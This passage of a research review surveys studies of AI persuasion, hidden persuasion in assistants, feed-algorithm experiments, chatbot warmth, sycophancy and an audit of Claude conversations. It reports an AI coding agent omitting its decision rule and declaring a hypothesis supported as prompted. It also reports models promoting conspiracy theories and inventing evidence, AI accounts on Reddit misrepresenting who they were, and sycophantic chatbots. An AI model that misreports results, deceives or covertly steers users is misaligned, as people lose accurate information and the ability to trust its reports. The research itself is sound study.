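A blunter instruction had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates barely changed. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, such as four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. Claude Code left out its decision rule instead of loosening it, then reported the conclusion the prompt had asked for. The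 original human teams' conclusions were also only loosely tied to their results, with the share of supportive tests explaining only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

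## Experiments on deliberate persuasion, in the laboratory and in daily use

In the experiments on advice and writing help, the AI system was mainly meant to assist. Other researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds and measure how far it succeeds. It succeeds easily in short, paid conversations. When one team hid a persuasive instruction in an assistant that people used for ordinary tasks, eight weeks of use had about a tenth of the effect of a single open argument.

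### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

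Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Conversation with either model moved people a little over 10 points, compared with about 7 for the message. These point figures are average shifts along the scale, not percentages of people who changed sides.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. That instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values were less persuasive than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which has worried people since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added less than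 half a point.

The more factual claims the models made, the less accurate those claims tended to be. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

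A small model can be persuasive. The researchers had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 draft replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at every turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting the biggest companies' models would therefore not stop a determined group from building its own persuasive chatbot.

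### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues. The table gives the results on the same kind of 100-point scale.

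| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among participants who began by opposing the position, AI brought 48% round to supporting it. The human groups managed between 24% and 34%.

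The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' length and speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

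So AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can deliver, which helps only if the other person is willing to read it. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence over a control group. AI increased it by 21 pence, more than three times as much. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The result still matters because it measures behaviour, which doesn't always change when opinions do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political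 actions* (2026) found sizable effects on actions such as signing petitions, but the conversations that changed attitudes most didn't reliably lead people to act.

### How quickly the effects fade

In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. For the comparison with human experts, 2,782 participants from the three attitude experiments rated the same issues again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

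About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another pound and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on this second decision.

The two follow-ups together suggest that persuasion doesn't fade at a steady rate. If 40% of an effect survived each month, only 1% would be left after five months. Most of a change in opinion may disappear within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. This inference is loose because the two studies used different models and the 95% interval around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgment were still present after two weeks, but it followed only 47 people, and two weeks is too soon to tell whether the shifts last.

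A remaining shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from a single conversation of about 14 minutes. If ten conversations on one issue each had the same lasting effect, the total would be 19 points. It could be far lower, because later conversations would probably repeat arguments the person had already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the effect of repeated conversations and name it as a question for future research.

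### Promoting and correcting false beliefs

If chatbots persuade people with facts, true claims might have an advantage over false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

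In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. On a 100-point scale, it raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, had about the same effects. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked them.

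Corrections worked well. After the chatbot had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, then used a second chatbot to rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly the claims participants had just read. Someone misled at home might never receive a correction, and the experiment doesn't show whether the false belief would have faded without one.

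Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments also helped. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at debunking them. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not, and setting out the facts often led it to argue the other side. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, which a fact-checker would struggle to catch by examining the claims one at a time.

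The last experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was told to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote these theories, though the other three developers had not.

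People's willingness to support a theory publicly changed differently from their belief in it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to draft a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking the theory cut the proportion who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Promoting it raised that proportion by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about their reputations than about their private beliefs, which would slow the spread of false beliefs from person to person.

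### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All of these participants had agreed to discuss a subject as part of a study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who could talk about whatever they liked. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups and, for the next eight weeks, paid them $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

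The researchers targeted people's opinions of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. They chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation.

For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of UBI. It added a sentence or two making its case when there was a natural opening, at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the same assistant without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

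| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on a three-question scale | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The shifts are towards whichever side the chatbot argued. On the three-question scale, the hidden effect only just passed the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance. On the $1,500 question, which they treated as a vote, they could not distinguish it from zero. The two treatments clearly differ, because there is a wide gap between their intervals on the scale.

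The hidden effect may still be harmful. With 2,566 people answering the final survey, the study could reliably detect a shift of only about 4 points on the $1,500 question, and the interval around its estimate reaches 3.7. That figure can't be applied directly to an election, because the assistant pushed supporters and opponents of UBI in opposite directions. A company trying to win a vote would push everyone the same way and could convert only those who weren't already on its side. If the company were promoting UBI, those would be the roughly 40% of participants who opposed it or were neutral. If 3.7% of such people switched, the result would move by about 1.5 points, enough to decide a close vote. At the central estimate of 1%, it would move by 0.4 points. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that effects this small could matter in a close election.

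### Why the hidden persuasion did so little

A pilot that the researchers ran during the first four weeks suggests that neither the models nor the instruction was too weak to change people's opinions, at least when they discussed the subject at length. The researchers paid all the participants to discuss social media with an assistant. Some had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest had one with instructions to be balanced. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 SD. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD, but by nine weeks it had shrunk to 0.03 SD, too small to distinguish from zero.

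In the main experiment, UBI seldom came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone with the persuasive assistant to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% never saw UBI mentioned. The assistant brought it up in about 3.4% of conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, its average effect on them was

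0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

or about a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. In other words, failing to reach people halved the effect, and something else had already made it five times weaker.

Much of that difference is probably due to brevity. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. A few more mentions didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier chats suggested they would give the assistant many openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those expected to give few, but their views shifted no more.

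Part of the difference is probably also due to the effect fading over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, while many people in the hidden group had last read about UBI weeks before. Among those who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure. This subgroup was not randomly assigned, so the evidence is only suggestive.

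Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long each effect lasted, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. The tenfold gap might not have lasted. If the open conversation's effect faded as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would have fallen from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month and about 0.05 SD after several months.

Participants with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, although they did not use it detectably less during the study. A company that made its assistant argue harder might persuade more people, but users would also notice the bias more often. However, a company could train a model to be persuasive rather than instruct it to be, and the study did not test that.

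### Protected, or not yet measured?

One explanation for the gap is that people in daily life pay little attention to political arguments, and when they do, they hear other messages as well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The other explanation is that the field studies were too short and too small to detect effects that build up slowly.

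There is good evidence that voters' attention is hard to get. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as the open one about UBI, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and change about 360 votes. If only 14% of that effect lasted until election day, about 50 votes would change.

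However cheap an AI conversation is, a campaign must also pay to reach people. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that AI would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform campaigning.

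Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the midterms, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, so Tadepalli sees no sign of a late swing caused by AI. But if polls can be wrong by four points for other reasons, comparing them with the results would not reveal a one-point shift. Tadepalli also notes that the covert influence campaigns OpenAI has exposed mostly failed to find an audience, but a more skilful campaign would be harder to expose.

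There is less evidence that competing messages protect people. UBI was little discussed, so participants probably heard few competing messages about it, yet the hidden persuasion still had little effect. Competing messages may help explain why opinions drift back over several months, but the follow-ups can't separate their effect from ordinary forgetting.

Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no sign that the hidden effect was growing. But the persuasive assistant argued its side in only about 1.2 conversations with the average user, so there was almost nothing to accumulate. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot gets few chances to slip in a subject nobody raised, but we can infer little from it about how hearing the same slant every week for three years would affect someone.

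Limited attention also protects people less when they raise the subject themselves. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At that rate, a billion conversations would include 100,000 requests for advice on how to vote. The people making these requests are already paying attention and have invited an answer, much like the participants in a laboratory experiment.

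Linch describes an experiment on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. AI accounts run by researchers in Zurich were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim, so part of their success was manipulation. But the forum's members were using it as usual and didn't know they were in an experiment. They had invited persuasion, and the analysts in the farming trial had likewise asked for help with the choices that the agent then influenced. A company would find few chances to promote UBI to people asking for recipes, but it could slant the answers to questions people already ask without having to raise the subject itself.

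## Experiments that switch a system on or off for weeks

To learn whether an influence can be reversed, researchers have to remove the system and see what people do next. Social media feeds suit such experiments because users can often turn off the algorithm that ranks posts and keep the rest of the platform. Researchers have also begun to run weeks-long experiments on chatbots, paying people to stop using them or changing how a chatbot behaves.

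### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this setting to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

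Before the experiment began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment moved about half of each group to the other feed and left the rest where they were. Comparing people moved off the chronological feed with those left on it gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of switching it off.

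| Feed before the study | Feed during the study | Shares Republican priorities | Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | Unfavourable to Zelensky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

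Switching the algorithm on raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also made people 5.5 points more likely to believe that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable (0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). Two of these differences look 0.1 points larger in the table because of rounding. Two of the three intervals nearly reach zero, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A combined measure of all the questions about policy and current news gives firmer evidence of a shift to the right, of 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21).

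Switching the algorithm off changed none of the three answers by more than a point. This estimate is more precise than the one for switching it on, because three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed. On the combined measure, the effect of switching off was 0.017 SD, and the reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the result would have been about −0.12 SD, far outside that interval.

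After only seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on and people who had switched it off both gave much the same answers as those who had used it throughout. The group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout answered differently, as one would expect if exposure to the algorithm has a lasting effect.

The algorithm seems to have changed people's opinions on particular issues, but neither switch had a detectable effect on which party they identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The shift in opinions came mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views barely changed, though the sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

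### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

To find out what the algorithm was showing people, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one algorithmic and one chronological. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed, and the share of liberal posts was 1.0 point higher. The feeds differed more in the kinds of accounts they showed than in their politics. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%.

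X may not have intended this. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which happened to be more conservative in that place and year. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts well before Elon Musk bought the company.

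The proposed explanation for the lasting effect is that users follow new accounts while the algorithm is on. The algorithm shows a user posts by activists she has never heard of. She likes some of the posts and follows the activists who wrote them. X then also shows their posts in her chronological feed, so she keeps seeing them after she turns the algorithm off.

Data from participants' accounts support each of these steps. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not change whom people followed. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds people would see was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. There had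 been no such difference before the experiment.

Following accounts probably explains only part of the effect. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by less than 4 points, while the share with an unfavourable view of Zelensky rose by more than 7. People who already followed such accounts may have added more of them, but some participants may have formed an opinion and kept it. The 60% figure is also imprecise, because the evidence on feeds comes from the few hundred participants who ran the extension.

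### Who had turned the algorithm off already

The main weakness of the experiment is that users had chosen their own starting feed. The experiment randomly assigned them to switch or stay, but their earlier choice determined whether switching meant turning the algorithm on or off. The people on the chronological feed had changed the default in their settings. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and more of them used X for news.

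Suppose that people who change their settings pay close attention to their feeds and react strongly to what they see, while people who keep the default hardly react. Switching the algorithm on would then change opinions in the attentive group, and switching it off would change nothing in the inattentive one. The results would look like those in the table even if the algorithm's influence ended as soon as it was switched off.

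Gauthier and colleagues tested part of this explanation by reweighting each group to match the other in age, education and similar characteristics. The difference between switching on and switching off remained. But they could not reweight for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control, and they acknowledge that these might explain some of the difference.

No group in this experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The study shows that switching it off didn't reverse the opinions of long-standing users within seven weeks, but it didn't measure how long new opinions lasted among people who had just acquired them. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for a random group, turn it off again and keep surveying them.

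### Why a null result at switch-off can mislead

Before the X experiment, the best evidence on feed algorithms came from a study during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Some kept the usual algorithm, and others got a chronological feed for three months. Meta could reject a research design on legal, privacy or practical grounds but had no say over what the academics published.

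People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Yet their political attitudes, knowledge of politics and feelings about the other party did not change detectably.

The Facebook study does not rule out political influence by the algorithm, because both groups had used it until the study began. Any lasting changes in whom they followed or what they believed would have cancelled out in the comparison, as in the earlier example of a population that kept half of every shift. The X experiment came closer to comparing users of the algorithm with people who had never used it, because a quarter of its participants were using the chronological feed when it began.

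The Meta study could have missed even an influence that was still growing, as figures from Cunningham (2023) show. The study could detect changes in affective polarization as small as about 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years, or about 0.03 SD a year, and participants answered the questions after six weeks on average. If the algorithm had caused the entire national increase, and switching it off had stopped that increase at once, the two groups would have differed by about 0.003 SD after six weeks, a tenth of what the study could detect.

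Cunningham roughly estimates that social media's total effect on polarization is 10 to 20 times larger than experiments of this kind would measure, but still doubts that social media is the main cause. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries have seen no similar rise. We can learn little about the long-run effect from the experiment's null result, so we need other kinds of evidence to estimate it.

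Indirect exposure to ranking may also have hidden some of the effect. Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* points out that people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may also change what people post. If angry posts get more readers, people may write more of them, and those posts reach chronological feeds too.

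Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) identified a further problem with the Meta study. After the election, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, so for part of the study, the people assigned the usual algorithm had this modified version instead. This matters most for the study's findings about misinformation, but it could also have narrowed any difference in attitudes between the groups.

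The X results don't prove that Facebook's algorithm had a lasting effect, because the two platforms differ too much. Politics made up about half of the posts that the extension recorded on X, but only about 14% of what Facebook users saw in 2020. The amount of politics on X may also help explain why its algorithm changed opinions when eight weeks of covert persuasion in an AI assistant hardly did, since X's users saw political posts every time they opened the app. Gauthier and colleagues say researchers need to test what happens when algorithms are switched on elsewhere.

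In both studies, turning a ranking algorithm on or off had little short-term effect on affective polarization. But a more targeted change to the feed can affect it within days. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that, in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, people felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and colder when they saw more. The numbers of reposts and likes did not change significantly. An on/off experiment changes thousands of posts at once, and the effects of some may offset those of others.

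If the accounts people follow preserve an algorithm's influence, leaving a platform should have a larger effect than switching off its ranking, because it also removes those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook for a month and became less polarized. However, Cunningham found that about half of that effect came from a question about which news people had recently seen, which hardly measures polarization. The two questions about feelings towards the parties showed no significant change. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the explanation.

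### Two weeks without a chatbot

A chatbot has no chronological mode, so the simplest way to switch it off is to block access to it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned half to avoid AI assistants for two weeks and the other half to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

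The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of their conversation topics were relationships or personal reflection. Nevertheless, the two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 SD. They also dealt with more people each day, and this difference grew over the two weeks. Their working hours and general mood did not change detectably. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. In this report's terms, ChatGPT had been influencing a small daily decision about whom to ask for help, and less contact with other people was a side effect.

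Two weeks after the break ended, 442 participants answered another survey, and the people who had taken the long break were still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. They also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, differences that had not been significant when the break ended. The increase in the loneliness effect from 0.10 SD at the end of the break could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the benefit was growing.

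It is less clear why the two-week group stayed less lonely. They reported using AI 0.43 SD less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records may have been too variable to reveal a modest change, or people may have cut back on other assistants. They may also have overestimated how much they had changed their habits. If they returned to their old level of use, something else must have kept them less lonely, perhaps a renewed habit of talking to colleagues.

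The size of the effect is also uncertain. About 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed in how lonely they were. The researchers adjusted for uneven dropout at the end of the two weeks and got similar results, but they did not do this for the later survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn $5.71.

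Unlike the people who turned off X's algorithm, these participants changed when they lost the system. One reason may be that people who quit ChatGPT have to find another way to get what they used it for, such as a recipe, whereas people who turn off a ranking algorithm still have a full feed, much of it from accounts the algorithm helped them find.

The break reduced loneliness more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but not among those who used it for more hours a day. This would fit an influence that built up over years, though early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Like the Meta study, this one had no group that had never used the system, so it can't show how lonely people would have been without ChatGPT.

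### A month with a chatbot that wants to be friends

Other researchers have left the chatbot in place and changed its manner. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of the open model Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity as it processed text. Adding the vector made the chatbot joke, describe feelings and express interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot formal and distant. Each participant had one of five settings for the whole month.

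After the first conversation, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because users had come to find the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A developer that tested the two styles only in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would enjoy the warm one.

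The chatbots became less appealing to participants, but attachment to them did not fall. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions scored 6 points higher than users of the cold ones, and their sadness rose faster. Yet they felt less understood by the chatbot over time. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this pattern occurs in one extra person for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one.

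At the end of the month, users of the warm versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. The effects on attachment and future companionship were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level. The warm versions made no detectable difference to users' emotional or social health. This is consistent with the finding that a break from ChatGPT reduced loneliness, because everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI system every weekday, whether it was warm or cold.

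The trial ended with the last conversation, so it is unknown whether participants stayed attached after losing the chatbot. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose it for good. That sadness could be the start of a lasting attachment, or it could be regret that passes in a few days.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation with a chatbot and answered questions about a month later. By then, the chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on how much they wanted AI companionship or whether they believed AI was conscious. The researchers measured both attitudes only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether one conversation was too little to change these attitudes or the change had faded.

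### Three weeks of agreement

Flattery may also change how people feel about those around them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations with a version of GPT-4o about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no chatbot.

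People normally prefer to take personal problems to friends and family rather than a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), even though they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that when a chatbot always makes people feel understood, friends seem like more work. In their data, satisfaction fell as people felt less understood by others relative to the chatbot.

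Most of these effects showed little sign of building up over time. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then held steady. But people did feel more understood by the chatbot as the three weeks went on, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that sycophancy can have "lasting effects", but they took their last measurements at the end of the three weeks. The experiment shows that the effects last while people keep using the chatbot, but not whether they continue after people stop. The group without a chatbot answered questions only at the beginning and end, so the weekly results on advice compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. They don't show how people would have felt about their friends without a chatbot.

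If the effects depend on continued use, people could escape them by switching chatbots, but many may not want to. In a related experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was better. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less enjoyable, but they were discussing investments and bags of coffee, while these 500 people had brought their own problems.

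## Records of use, published text and audits of model answers

Experiments include tens of thousands of people at most, and nearly all of them know they are taking part in a study. Chatbot conversations, published writing and models' answers to standard questions provide evidence on a much larger scale, but they have no comparison group.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that could reduce people's control over their own lives. Two of the four work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

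They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions go against her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her view of reality. It might pressure her into putting economic needs above wildlife against her own values, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might know what she thinks but have no time to write a public comment, and send one drafted by the chatbot that misstates her position, which would distort only her action.

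Transcripts seldom show what users value or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for harm. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and knows more, but whether this happens depends on how the doctor behaves.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as potential | A severe case | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
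|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The chatbot supports false or doubtful beliefs | It confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action | The user leaves decisions that involve values to the chatbot | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

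The 1.5 million conversations took place between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To protect users' privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. For a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean

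0.00076 × 100,000,000 = 76,000 conversations a day

The number of people having these conversations is unknown, because the researchers rated each conversation separately and could not tell when several came from the same user. It would be 76,000 if each person had one such conversation a day, or 532,000 if each had one a week. The calculation also assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

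Small rating errors can greatly change a count of something this rare. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. The first screening also missed a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the count too low. The researchers present their figures as a broad picture rather than a precise count.

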